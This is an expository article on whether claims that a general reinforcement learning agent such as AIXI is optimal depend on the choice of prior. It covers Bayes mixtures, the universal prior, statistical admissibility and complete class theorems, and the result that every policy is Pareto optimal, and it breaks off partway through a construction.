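# Can claims that a general agent is optimal avoid depending on an arbitrary prior?

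## Agents, environments and the prior in a claim of optimality

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, agents learn by trial and error to collect reward in environments they do not know. Researchers have proved that some agents are optimal, meaning that no other agent does better by a stated measure. For a narrow task, the measure can be simple, such as the average score in one game. A general agent may face any of a vast number of environments and will do well in some and badly in others, so the measure has to combine its results across them, usually as a weighted average. The weights form a prior, a set of positive numbers that someone assigns to the environments before any data come in. An agent with the highest weighted average is Bayes-optimal for that prior.

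Changing the weights given to environments can change which agent does best on average. For very general agents, no set of weights is clearly the right one, so a claim of optimality raises the question of which environments the average covers and why they are weighted that way. Some theorists defend a particular prior, while others look for a standard of optimality that doesn't need one.

### The interaction loop and the value of a policy

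Nearly all of this work uses a loop between an agent and its environment, which Leike (2016) describes in full generality in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step t, the agent takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. Leike gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

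A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the action just taken. Neither definition limits memory, so an environment may respond to something the agent did a million steps ago. It may also contain regions that the agent can never leave. Most practical work rules out the first possibility by assumption, and often the second too, but the general theory allows both.

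A sum of rewards over an endless future can be infinite, so the theory discounts later rewards. Under geometric discounting, the most common scheme, a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as a reward now, for some γ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π in an environment ν is its expected discounted reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

V(π, ν) = (1 − γ) · E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

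A policy that earns 0.5 at every step has value 0.5. The discount also sets how far ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the total weight.

If the agent knew its environment, finding the best policy would be a planning problem. It might be hard to compute, but it would have a definite answer and need no prior. Leike states the harder problem as choosing a policy that maximises expected reward in any member of a given class of environments. He is deliberately vague about how much reward in one environment should make up for a loss in another.

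### Averaging over environments

A prior settles that trade. Write w(ν) for the weight on environment ν. The Bayes mixture is

ξ = Σ w(ν) ν

where the sum runs over every environment in the class. The mixture gives a probability for each percept and so works as an environment itself, and the value of a policy in it, at the start, is the weighted average of the policy's values:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

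The Bayes-optimal policy maximises this quantity. As the history grows, Bayes's rule shifts weight towards the environments that gave the observed percepts a high probability. The policy needs no separate rule for exploration, since it will try an unfamiliar action whenever the expected gain from what it may learn exceeds the expected loss of reward. But the prior fixes both expectations at the outset.

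A small example shows how the best choice depends on the prior. Suppose there are two environments, ν₁ and ν₂, and two actions. The familiar action pays 0.5 at every step in both environments. The new action always pays 1 in ν₁ and 0 in ν₂. Let w be the prior weight on ν₁, and let the discount factor γ be 0.9. An agent that always takes the familiar action has value 0.5. An agent that tries the new action keeps taking it in ν₁, for a value of 1. In ν₂ it loses one step and then returns to the familiar action, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Its average value is w + 0.45(1 − w), so trying the new action is better exactly when w is greater than 1/11, or about 0.09.

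So an agent with w = 0.10 tries the new action at once. An agent with w = 0.08 takes the familiar action and learns nothing about the new one, so it faces the same choice with the same weights at every later step. If the true environment is ν₁, the first agent earns 1 at every step and the second earns 0.5, although each is Bayes-optimal for its own prior.

### The universal prior, the reference machine and AIXI

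With two environments one might just argue about w. The general theory takes in every environment that a computer program could simulate, and here the best-known proposal goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 suggested weighting hypotheses by the length of the programs that produce them. Fix a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program; in effect, fix a programming language. Let K(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on U, a quantity with the name Kolmogorov complexity. The universal prior then gives ν the weight

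w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so ten extra bits reduce the weight to 1/1024. Every environment in the class still has some positive weight. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) presents the scheme as a compromise between Occam's razor, which favours simple hypotheses, and Epicurus's principle of keeping every hypothesis that fits the data.

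The class contains the lower semicomputable environments, those whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below, without necessarily giving a bound on the remaining error. A universal mixture can also be defined by giving U a random string of coin flips as its program and taking the probability that its output matches the percepts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, treat the two definitions as equivalent, though they need not give identical probabilities.

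AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent that is Bayes-optimal under a universal prior. For an agent that lives m steps, without discounting, Hutter's rule for the action at step k is

a_k = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ(e_k … e_m | history, a_k … a_m)

where each "max" runs over the agent's next action and each Σ over the percept that follows. Working from the inside out, the formula totals the reward of each possible future, weights it by its probability in the mixture, and picks the best action at each of the agent's own moves. No computer can carry this out exactly, because no program computes K. AIXI is a theoretical ideal, and people cite it as the upper limit of what an agent could achieve.

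Hutter described the theory as "parameter-free", argued that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", and noted in passing that the model depends "(slightly)" on the choice of universal Turing machine. More recently, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-authored, states the claim more carefully. AIXI gets the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the universal prior's weights, but not the highest reward in each environment. The report maintains that this prior is not arbitrary, since algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles, but concedes that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

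The usual reason for thinking the machine unimportant is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and U′ there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c

The proof is that putting an interpreter for U′ in front of a program for U′ makes it a program for U, and the same works in reverse. The constant is the length of the longer interpreter, which does not depend on x.

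The theorem is useful for prediction. Someone who uses Solomonoff's prior to predict a computable binary sequence makes at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity in mistakes, so changing the machine changes that bound only by a constant. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives a version in bits, in which the predictor's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any rival by at most the length of the rival's shortest program on U. Young also points out that a poor enough choice of U makes such bounds arbitrarily large. The theorem fixes c for a given pair of machines, but c has no upper limit across pairs. An interpreter of only 100 bits can change a single weight by a factor of about 10^30.

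The theorem gives much less for action. Leike and Hutter argue that AIXI can have no invariance theorem, and support this by constructing universal priors under which it behaves very badly. In the two-action example, suppose the prior includes only ν₁ and ν₂, and the shortest program for ν₁ is d bits longer than the one for ν₂. The weight on ν₁ is then 1/(1 + 2^d). The agent tries the new action at d = 3, where this weight is 1/9, but never tries it at d = 4, where the weight is 1/17. A difference of one bit, which is negligible by the theorem's standards, can therefore halve the agent's income permanently.

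### Two senses in which a prior can be arbitrary

People who call a prior arbitrary may mean that nothing in the problem fixes it. The general problem specifies a class of environments but not their weights. The universal prior reduces the choice of infinitely many weights to the choice of one machine, but someone still has to choose that machine.

They may also mean, as a separate complaint, that the prior's effect never fades. An arbitrary prior does little lasting harm if the data outweigh it, as they do in sequence prediction. The next symbol arrives whatever the predictor guessed, and Solomonoff proved that the predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever the source is computable. An agent, however, sees only the consequences of what it does. Leike shows that a Bayesian agent comes to estimate the value of its own policy correctly, but that it may still misjudge actions it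 does not take. The agent with w = 0.08 correctly expects to earn 0.5 per step, but it is wrong about the other action and never collects the evidence that would correct it.

This can happen without traps or infinite classes. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, observe that Bayesian agents can fail to be optimal even in a finite class of deterministic environments that all have positive weight. The example above is such a class. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI, which uses a universal prior, retains that prior's bias indefinitely. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, likewise states that AIXI does not converge to acting optimally under a bad universal prior.

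A defender of Bayes-optimality could therefore try to show that something singles out the prior, in which case it hardly matters that the prior's effect lasts. Or they could try to show that experience will remove that effect, which they would have to argue from the environments and how much the agent explores them.

### Regret and traps

Regret measures performance in one environment at a time, so it seems to avoid the need for a prior. A policy's regret after m steps in environment μ is the expected total reward of the best policy for μ minus the policy's own. Theorists call a class of environments learnable when a single algorithm guarantees that regret grows more slowly than m in every member, so that the average loss per step tends to zero. In the two-action example, the agent that never tries the new action has regret m/2 in ν₁. An agent that tries it once has regret 0 in ν₁ and 0.5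 in ν₂, however long it runs. The class is easy to learn, and the first agent fails only because of its prior.

Some classes of environments are not learnable by any agent because they contain traps. A trap is a part of an environment that the agent cannot leave and in which the reward it can reach is permanently lower. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal case with two environments. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. A policy that starts with a is optimal in the first environment and gets no reward in the second. Choosing the first action at random only divides the expected loss between the environments, so every algorithm has regret that grows in proportion to m in at least one of them. The first reward reveals which environment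 the agent is in, but an agent already in the trap cannot use that knowledge. A Bayesian agent starts with the action that is safe in whichever environment its prior gives more weight, so the prior alone determines the choice.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise, so the agent cannot ignore it, but it might also lead to a disaster the agent cannot risk. According to the paper, high reward cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions, for instance that every error is recoverable or that the agent can consult a mentor.

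### Two tests for a standard of optimality

A standard of optimality for general agents is vacuous if every policy meets it. Even definitions that look demanding can be vacuous. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well as it in every environment and better in at least one.

A standard that does exclude policies may still depend on a free choice that plays the same role as the prior. Legg–Hutter intelligence, a proposed measure of machine intelligence, scores a policy by its value across all computable environments with universal weights. AIXI has the highest possible score if it and the measure use the same reference machine. But that score is again V(π, ξ), so the measure depends on the choice of reference machine, as the agent does. The class of environments and the set of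 policies being compared can play a similar role. The discount can too, since Genewein and colleagues note that the trade-off between near and distant rewards has no unique optimal solution when a task has no fixed end.

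## What admissibility and the complete class theorems prove in statistics

Statisticians were using Pareto optimality decades before anyone applied it to general agents. They call it admissibility, and in their problems it does exclude some rules. They also proved complete class theorems, which show that under certain conditions every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior. How much these theorems establish depends on the conditions and on what "some prior" means. They can seem to derive a prior from a premise that nobody disputes, because admissibility is defined without reference to a prior.

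### Risk, dominance and complete classes

The theory is the work of Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, laid out its foundations. A decision problem has a set of possible states of nature, exactly one of which is true, and a set of actions. The statistician sees data X whose distribution depends on the true state θ, takes an action, and suffers a loss L that depends on the action and on θ. A decision rule δ gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible data set. Its risk in state θ is its expected loss when θ is true:

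R(θ, δ) = E_θ[ L(θ, δ(X)) ]

A rule's risk function consists of one such number for each state. States correspond to environments, rules to policies, and risk to 1 minus value. The definitions and the main proof below use only these risks, so they still apply when an agent's actions affect what it observes.

A rule δ′ dominates δ if R(θ, δ′) ≤ R(θ, δ) in every state, with strict inequality in at least one. A rule is admissible if no rule dominates it. A set of rules is a complete class if every rule outside the set is dominated by some rule inside it. It is an essentially complete class if, for every rule outside the set, some rule inside has equal or lower risk in every state. A statistician can therefore ignore the rules outside an essentially complete class without having to accept higher risk in any state.

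Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*, define a complete class more weakly than Wald does, as one that contains every admissible rule. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, give an example in which the difference matters. There is one state, an action is any number greater than 0 and at most 1, and the loss equals the number chosen. Whatever number c a rule picks, c/2 is better, so no rule is admissible. The empty set is therefore complete under the weaker definition, even though it contains no rule to choose.

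### Bayes rules with positive weights are admissible

One direction of the link between priors and admissibility has a short proof. Suppose there are k states, a prior gives each a positive weight π_j, and δ has the lowest weighted average risk, Σ π_j R(θ_j, δ), which is finite. If some δ′ dominated δ, each term π_j R(θ_j, δ′) would be at most π_j R(θ_j, δ), and at least one would be strictly smaller. The sum for δ′ would then be lower than the sum for δ. This contradicts the choice of δ, so δ is admissible.

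The proof only requires the weights to be positive. It also works for a countable class of environments, because values lie between 0 and 1. AIXI is therefore admissible in its class no matter which reference machine defines the prior.

If a state has zero weight, the argument can fail. With all the weight on state 1, rules with risks (1, 5) and (1, 9) are both Bayes-optimal, though the first dominates the second. If the states form a continuum, no prior can give every state positive weight. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, handle a compact set of states by requiring that the prior give positive weight to every open region and that risks vary continuously with the state. An improvement at one state then extends to nearby states, which together have positive weight.

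### The complete class theorem for finitely many states

The converse is harder to prove. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved under conditions he called weak that the Bayes rules for all possible priors form an essentially complete class. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, treated the case of finitely many states and decisions, where the proof is geometric.

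Each rule corresponds to a point in k-dimensional space whose coordinates are the rule's risks in the k states. We assume these risks are finite. The set of all these points is the risk set, S. It is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points lies inside it, because a statistician can flip a biased coin and follow one rule on heads and another on tails. The risk of this mixed rule in each state is the average of the two rules' risks, weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails.

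Now take an admissible rule δ\* with risk point r\*, and let Q be the set of points that lie strictly below r\* in every coordinate. S and Q have no point in common, since a rule with its risk point in Q would dominate δ\*. Any two convex sets with no common point have a hyperplane between them, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. So there are numbers π₁, …, π_k, not all zero, such that

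π₁q₁ + … + π_k q_k ≤ π₁s₁ + … + π_k s_k

for every q in Q and every s in S. The vector π is perpendicular to the hyperplane. None of its coordinates is negative: Q contains points with arbitrarily low values of any coordinate, so if π_j were negative, lowering q_j far enough would push the left side above the right. Q also contains points as close to r\* as one likes, so the inequality still holds with r\* in place of q. Dividing π by the sum of its coordinates gives weights that add up to 1, and the inequality becomes

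Σ π_j R(θ_j, δ\*) ≤ Σ π_j R(θ_j, δ) for every rule δ.

So δ\* is Bayes-optimal for the prior π. The ratio of two weights is the rate at which δ\* trades loss in one state against loss in another.

This shows that admissible rules are Bayes. For the Bayes rules to form a complete class, every inadmissible rule must also be dominated by an admissible one. This holds if the risk set S is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. Among the points of S that are no higher than the inadmissible rule's point in any coordinate, take one with the lowest sum of coordinates. No rule dominates it, because a dominating rule would have a lower sum.

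Some of the weights π_j may be zero. David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick proved that they can all be positive if there are finitely many states and every rule is a mixture of finitely many others. In that case, a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes for a prior whose weights are all positive.

An example from Polson and Zantedeschi shows that in other problems a zero weight can be unavoidable. A forecaster predicts flips of a coin whose probability of heads, θ, is either 0.3 or 0.7. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. One rule always forecasts 0.3, whatever the earlier flips were. If θ = 0.3, this rule has lower risk than any other, so it is admissible. It is Bayes for the prior that gives θ = 0.3 all the weight. No prior with positive weight on both states would produce it, because the forecast would then change with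 the data.

### An example with two states

Suppose there are two states and no data, so that risk is just loss. Let w be the weight on state 1.

| Rule | Loss in state 1 | Loss in state 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 5 | 5 − 4w |
| b | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 5 | 1 | 1 + 4w |

Rule b has the lowest average when 2 ≤ 5 − 4w and 2 ≤ 1 + 4w, which means w is between 1/4 and 3/4. Rule a is best when w is above 3/4, and rule c is best when w is below 1/4. All three are admissible. So are the mixtures of a with b, which are Bayes only at w = 3/4, and the mixtures of b with c, which are Bayes only at w = 1/4. A mixture of a with c is not admissible. For example, choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected loss of 3 in both states, so b dominates it.

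If a rule e that loses 3.5 in both states replaces b, neither a nor c dominates e, since each loses 5 in one state. But e is not Bayes for any w, because a's average loss is at most 3 when w ≥ 1/2 and c's is at most 3 when w ≤ 1/2. If only a, c and e were available, e would be admissible without being Bayes, and the theorem would be false.

The result holds when randomisation is allowed. The fair coin between a and c has an expected loss of 3 in each state and dominates e, as does any coin that picks a with a probability between 3/8 and 5/8. Without randomisation, the risk set is three separate points, so the step in the proof that relies on convexity fails. Policies in the general theory of agents may also randomise, so that step carries over to them.

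### Infinitely many states: the mean of a normal distribution

Most statistical problems have infinitely many states, and for these the theorem needs further conditions. Duanmu and Roy report that Wald's 1947 results assume a compact set of states, which rules out the standard problem of estimating an unknown mean that could be any real number.

Consider that problem with one observation x from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and squared error loss. The obvious estimate of θ is x itself, which has a risk of 1 in every state. This estimate is admissible but not Bayes. For priors with finite variance, a short calculation shows that it is not Bayes. Under squared error the Bayes estimate is the posterior mean, so if x were Bayes, E[θx] would equal E[x²]. Since x is unbiased, E[θx] also equals E[θ²]. Then E[(x − θ)²] = E[x²] − 2E[θx] + E[θ²] would be 0, but the expected squared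 error is 1.

However, the estimate x is a limit of Bayes rules. If the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance K, the Bayes estimate is x·K/(K + 1) and its average risk is K/(K + 1). As K grows, the Bayes estimate approaches x, and the gap between its average risk and that of x, 1/(K + 1), shrinks to zero.

Blyth's method uses the same priors to prove that x is admissible. Suppose that some rule dominated x. Risks are continuous in this problem, so the rule would improve on x by at least some ε > 0 throughout an interval of length ℓ. Under the prior with variance K, that interval has a probability of about ℓ/√(2πK) when K is large, so the average improvement would be at least about εℓ/√(2πK). But no rule can improve the average by more than 1/(K + 1), which is smaller than εℓ/√(2πK) for large K, so the supposition leads to a contradiction.

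Some statisticians describe x as Bayes in an extended sense, for a prior that spreads weight evenly over the whole real line. This prior is improper, meaning its total weight is infinite, but mechanically applying Bayes's rule to it gives a normal posterior with mean x. Duanmu and Roy trace the idea to Jerome Sacks and cite later work showing that for a broad family of models, under conditions on the loss, every admissible estimate is Bayes for a prior that may be improper. They consider this outside strict Bayesian theory. A known problem with improper priors is that an overall expectation can fall outside the range of the conditional expectations that should average to it.

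### Stein's counterexample

Allowing limits and improper priors brings in the missing admissible rules, but it brings in inadmissible ones too. Charles Stein discovered this in the 1950s, in a version of the same problem with several unknown means. Let x be a single observation in d dimensions, normal around a vector θ with variance 1 in each coordinate, and let the loss be the total squared error. The estimate x has risk d everywhere. It is still a limit of Bayes rules and still Bayes for the flat improper prior. But when d is at least 3, the James–Stein estimate

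(1 − (d − 2)/‖x‖²) · x

dominates it. Its risk is d − (d − 2)² E[1/‖x‖²], which is below d for every θ. When θ is zero the risk is exactly 2, so with ten unknown means the estimate removes four fifths of the expected loss. The result surprised statisticians because the ten quantities may have nothing to do with each other, yet the estimate of each one uses the data on all of them.

Blyth's argument depends on the dimension d. Under normal priors with variance K in each coordinate, the gap between x and the Bayes estimate is d/(K + 1), so it falls in proportion to 1/K, while the probability of any fixed region falls in proportion to K^(−d/2). The gap shrinks faster than the probability in one dimension, which produced the contradiction, but more slowly in three, so the argument no longer rules out a dominating rule. In two dimensions x is still admissible, but the proof needs a different sequence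 of priors.

*The Bayesian Way* (2025), a survey of Bayesian statistics, describes a Bayesian reading of the James–Stein estimate. If the prior for θ is normal with variance τ² in each coordinate, the Bayes estimate multiplies x by 1 − 1/(1 + τ²). The statistician does not know τ², but under this prior (d − 2)/‖x‖² is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + τ²), and substituting it gives the James–Stein formula. The resulting estimate is not a Bayes rule, because its "prior" depends on the data. It is also not admissible, since, as Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi point out, other estimates dominate it. One of them replaces the multiplier with zero whenever it would be negative.

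*The Bayesian Way* treats the link between admissibility and Bayes rules as a compelling justification of Bayesian methods, even for non-Bayesians, if improper priors are allowed. But Stein's example shows that a rule that is Bayes under an improper prior can be inadmissible, because another rule can do better in every state.

### Priors with infinitesimal weights

Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility Is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals*, restored an exact equivalence between admissibility and Bayes optimality by letting priors use infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. Using nonstandard analysis, which adds infinitesimals to the real numbers, they proved that a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal among the ordinary rules for some prior that gives every state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight.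 They assume that any mixture of available rules is also available, that losses have a lower bound and that risks are finite, but they don't need compactness or continuity.

One half has the same easy proof as before. If a rival did better than the rule in some state and no worse in the others, it would have a lower average, because that state has positive weight, however small.

The proof of the other half starts with an admissible rule, finitely many rival rules and all mixtures of those rivals. It shows that a finite set of states is enough to establish that no rival or mixture dominates the admissible rule. Blackwell and Girshick's theorem then gives a positive prior on those states. Nonstandard analysis provides "hyperfinite" sets, which can contain every ordinary state and every ordinary rule, and theorems about finite sets also apply to them. Applying the finite result to these sets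 gives a single prior that works for all the ordinary states and rules at once.

For example, the constant forecast of 0.3 is Bayes among ordinary rules under a prior that gives θ = 0.7 an infinitesimal weight and θ = 0.3 the rest. Any other ordinary rule does worse by an ordinary amount at 0.3. It can gain at most an ordinary amount at 0.7, and the infinitesimal weight makes that gain negligible. The constant forecast is not Bayes among all the rules in the larger system, because a forecast that moved infinitesimally with the data would do slightly better.

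An earlier theorem of Duanmu and Roy shows why the exact conditions matter. They call a rule Bayes in a nonstandard sense if its average risk is within an infinitesimal of the best. This is equivalent to extended admissibility, which is weaker than admissibility because it excludes a rule only if some other rule beats it by at least a fixed amount in every state. In Stein's problem, when the prior variance K is infinite, the average risk of x exceeds the best by d/(K + 1), which is infinitesimal. So x is extended admissible in every dimension, although it is inadmissible in three or more.

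Duanmu and colleagues argue that their prior, unlike an improper one, does not weaken the notion of a prior, since it has a total weight of 1 and obeys the usual laws of probability within the larger number system. They also used their method to prove that the Graybill–Deal estimator, a well-known way of combining two samples of unknown variance, is admissible within a certain class of unbiased estimators. But the theorem is even less help than Wald's to a decision maker choosing a prior. It proves that a prior exists without constructing one, and that prior may give almost every state a negligible weight. If one state has an ordinary weight and another an infinitesimal one, no finite amount of ordinary evidence will raise the second to an ordinary weight.

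### Finitely additive priors

Another repair keeps probabilities as real numbers but drops the standard requirement that they be countably additive. Countable additivity means that, for any finite or infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. A finitely additive probability need only satisfy this for finite sequences, so it can be uniform over all the whole numbers, giving each one probability 0 and the whole set probability 1.

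Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory*, allow such probabilities both as priors and as the coins in randomised rules. Their only other assumption is that the loss has a lower bound. They prove that the admissible rules then form a complete class, the smallest there is, and that every one of them is Bayes. (They prove a companion result for minimax rules.)

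Their motivating example has just two states, so trouble can arise even when the set of states is finite. A forecaster gives a probability p to an event and 1 − p to its complement. The loss is the sum of the two squared errors, plus 0.5 for each forecast that does not fall on the correct side of 1/2. If p is slightly above 1/2, the risks are close to 0.5 when the event happens and 1.5 when it does not. If p is slightly below, they are close to 1.5 and 0.5. At exactly 1/2, both are 1. No forecast attains the limiting pairs (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), so the risk set lacks part of its boundary. A forecaster who uses a biased coin to choose between a forecast just above 1/2 and one just below comes close to the missing part, and can always improve by moving both forecasts closer to 1/2. Many rules here are inadmissible even though no admissible rule dominates them.

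A finitely additive probability distribution over p can attain the limit exactly, because it can assign probability 1 to the interval between 1/2 and 1/2 + ε for every ε > 0.

These priors have drawbacks. Schervish and colleagues construct one for which no Bayes rule exists, because the average risks of the available rules come arbitrarily close to a lower bound that none reaches. And since a finitely additive prior can give every single state zero weight, being Bayes for it does not guarantee admissibility. Duanmu and colleagues find a condition that guarantees admissibility, and that every admissible rule meets when risks are bounded and the set of rules is compact. The condition is that for every state and every ε > 0, there is a finitely additive prior that gives the state positive weight and under which the rule's average risk exceeds the infimum over all rules by at most ε times that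 weight. The prior may differ for each state and each ε, so the condition does not identify a single prior for the rule.

### Four standards that do not imply one another

Admissibility is also only one of several standards for statistical procedures. Polson and Zantedeschi consider systems with four parts: a predictor, a running test of a hypothesis, a prediction set meant to contain the next outcome with a stated probability, and a strategy for repeated forecasts. They require the predictor to be admissible in Wald's sense. The test must stay valid no matter when the user stops, and no other valid test may provide at least as much evidence in every case and more in some. The prediction set must reach its stated probability and have the shortest expected length among the sets in a declared family that do so. The strategy's average loss must converge, in every state, to the loss of someone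 who knew the state.

They prove that none of the four standards implies another by constructing, for each ordered pair, a system that meets the first standard and fails the second. One of these systems uses the forecaster that always announces 0.3 as its predictor. This predictor is admissible, but if the true probability is 0.7, its expected loss is about 0.950 per flip, against 0.611 for a forecaster who knows the true probability. The difference of 0.339 per flip stays the same however many flips are observed.

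Most of the other constructions are weaker evidence, because they combine a good part with a bad one. For instance, to show that good long-run forecasts do not imply an admissible predictor, Polson and Zantedeschi pair a sound strategy with a separate predictor that announces the observed frequency of heads. After five tails in a row, this predictor gives heads a probability of zero and risks an infinite loss. The rule that adds half a head and half a tail to the counts dominates it. Polson and Zantedeschi acknowledge that the result may look like a matter of definition. They also stress that one predictor can meet both standards, since on a range of coins that excludes probabilities near 0 and 1, a Bayesian predictor with a smooth prior over that whole range is admissible and reaches the best long-run average.

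The constant forecaster matters for general agents because it fails to learn even though learning would require no sacrifice and the data arrive whatever it does. It is still admissible, and only a further condition on the prior rules it out.

### Which prior

Where the complete class theorem holds, it guarantees that each admissible rule minimises expected loss under some prior, but it gives no reason to prefer one admissible rule to another. In the two-state example, a and c are both admissible, even though they differ as much as the problem allows. Van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, observes that for someone who minimises expected loss, asking which prior to use is equivalent to asking which admissible action to take. The theorem therefore does not determine which prior to use either.

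The prior that the theorem supplies need not be anyone's opinion about the states, either. Rule b is Bayes for every w from 1/4 to 3/4, so following it reveals little about w. The range also depends on the scale of the losses. Doubling every loss in state 1 gives the three rules losses of (2, 5), (4, 2) and (10, 1), and b is then Bayes for w from 1/7 to 3/5. The same rules are still admissible, because dominance compares losses only within a state, so admissibility cannot distinguish a likely state from one with large losses.

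The theorem also doesn't give a practical test of whether a rule is admissible. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi note that nobody can check every prior to see whether a given rule is optimal for one of them. Statisticians used the sample mean for well over a century before Stein showed that, with three or more unknown means, another estimate is better in every state.

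## Why every policy is admissible when the class of environments is rich

The complete class theorems start from a set of states chosen for the problem, such as the possible values of an unknown mean, and admissibility excludes some decision rules over that set. The general theory of agents treats every computable environment as a possible state, and every policy is admissible over that class.

### Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal

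*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves that a Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal in any finite or countable class of environments if the prior gives each environment positive weight. The proof is the short argument about positive weights from statistics. Hutter also proved a version for discounted rewards that holds after every history, so the agent can never find a policy to switch to that dominates the one it is following.

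A policy designed for the true environment would beat AIXI there, though it would probably do worse in others. Hutter therefore asked whether any policy could beat AIXI in one environment without doing worse in any other, and the theorem shows that none can. He described Pareto optimality as necessary for an agent that aims to be optimal, but did not claim that it was sufficient.

Papers still list Pareto optimality among AIXI's merits. *Quantum AIXI* (2025), which extends the theory to quantum information, states without qualification that AIXI is Pareto optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* counts the property among AIXI's "nice optimality results". Both statements are correct, but a policy that repeats one action forever is also Pareto optimal.

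### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that every policy is admissible in any class that contains all the lower semicomputable environments. Suppose that some policy σ dominates an arbitrary policy π. Then σ does better than π in at least one environment, so the two must act differently after some history that both can reach, and early enough for the later rewards to count. Let h be the shortest such history, k the step at which the policies first act differently, and a the action that π takes at that step.

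We can build an environment μ that produces the percepts recorded in h for the first k − 1 steps, whatever the agent does. If the agent takes action a at step k, the reward is 1 at that step and at every later one. If it takes any other action, the reward is 0 from step k on.

Both policies take the same actions until they reach h, so they collect the same rewards up to that point. Then π takes a and earns 1 forever, while σ takes another action and earns 0. Under geometric discounting the difference in value is

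V(π, μ) − V(σ, μ) = γ^(k−1)

which is positive. With γ = 0.99 and policies that first part at step 101, it is about 0.37. So σ does worse than π in μ and does not dominate it after all.

This contradiction requires μ to be in the class. A program for μ has to store only the percepts in h and the single action a, a finite amount of data. It doesn't need to compute what π would do elsewhere, so μ is computable even when π is not. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments". A single buddy environment cannot rule out every policy that might dominate π, but there is one for each history after which such a policy might act differently from π.

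Restricting the class to environments with finite memory doesn't help either, because the environment μ needs only k + 2 states: one for each step up to the parting, one in which the reward is always 1, and one in which it is always 0. Leike and Hutter note that μ is a finite-state partially observable Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, but the agent sees only percepts, which may not reveal the state.

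The theorem holds even without traps. In μ, a single wrong action loses the agent all its later reward, but we can change μ so that action a earns 1 at step k, any other action earns 0 at that step, and every action earns 0.5 from then on. No mistake now has lasting effects, yet π still beats σ by (1 − γ)γ^(k−1). The proof needs only an environment where one action, after one particular history, makes some difference to reward, however brief.

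Leike later extended the theorem to policies that randomise and to any class that contains the computable environments whose percept probabilities sum to 1. Two randomising policies may part by giving the same action different probabilities. Choose an action a to which π gives a higher probability after h than σ does, and let P be the probability that the agent's earlier actions match those in h. This probability is the same for both policies, because h is the first point at which they differ. If the environment also pays 0 forever after any earlier departure from the recorded actions, the difference in value is

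V(π, μ) − V(σ, μ) = (π(a | h) − σ(a | h)) · P · γ^(k−1)

where π(a | h) is the probability that π gives to a after h. All three factors are positive, so the argument goes through as before. Leike concludes that the result disqualifies Pareto optimality as a useful standard for general reinforcement learning.

### Every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior

In finite statistical problems, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior. So if every policy is admissible, we might expect every policy to be Bayes-optimal for some prior too. A direct construction shows that this is true, at least for policies that don't randomise.

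Take any such policy f. Suppose the agent is in one of the worlds 1, 2, 3 and so on, where world N ends after N steps and has prior probability 2^(−N). In every world, fair coin flips determine what the agent observes, whatever it does. The reward is 0 until the last step, when it is 1 if the agent's last action is the one f prescribes for the history so far, and 0 otherwise.

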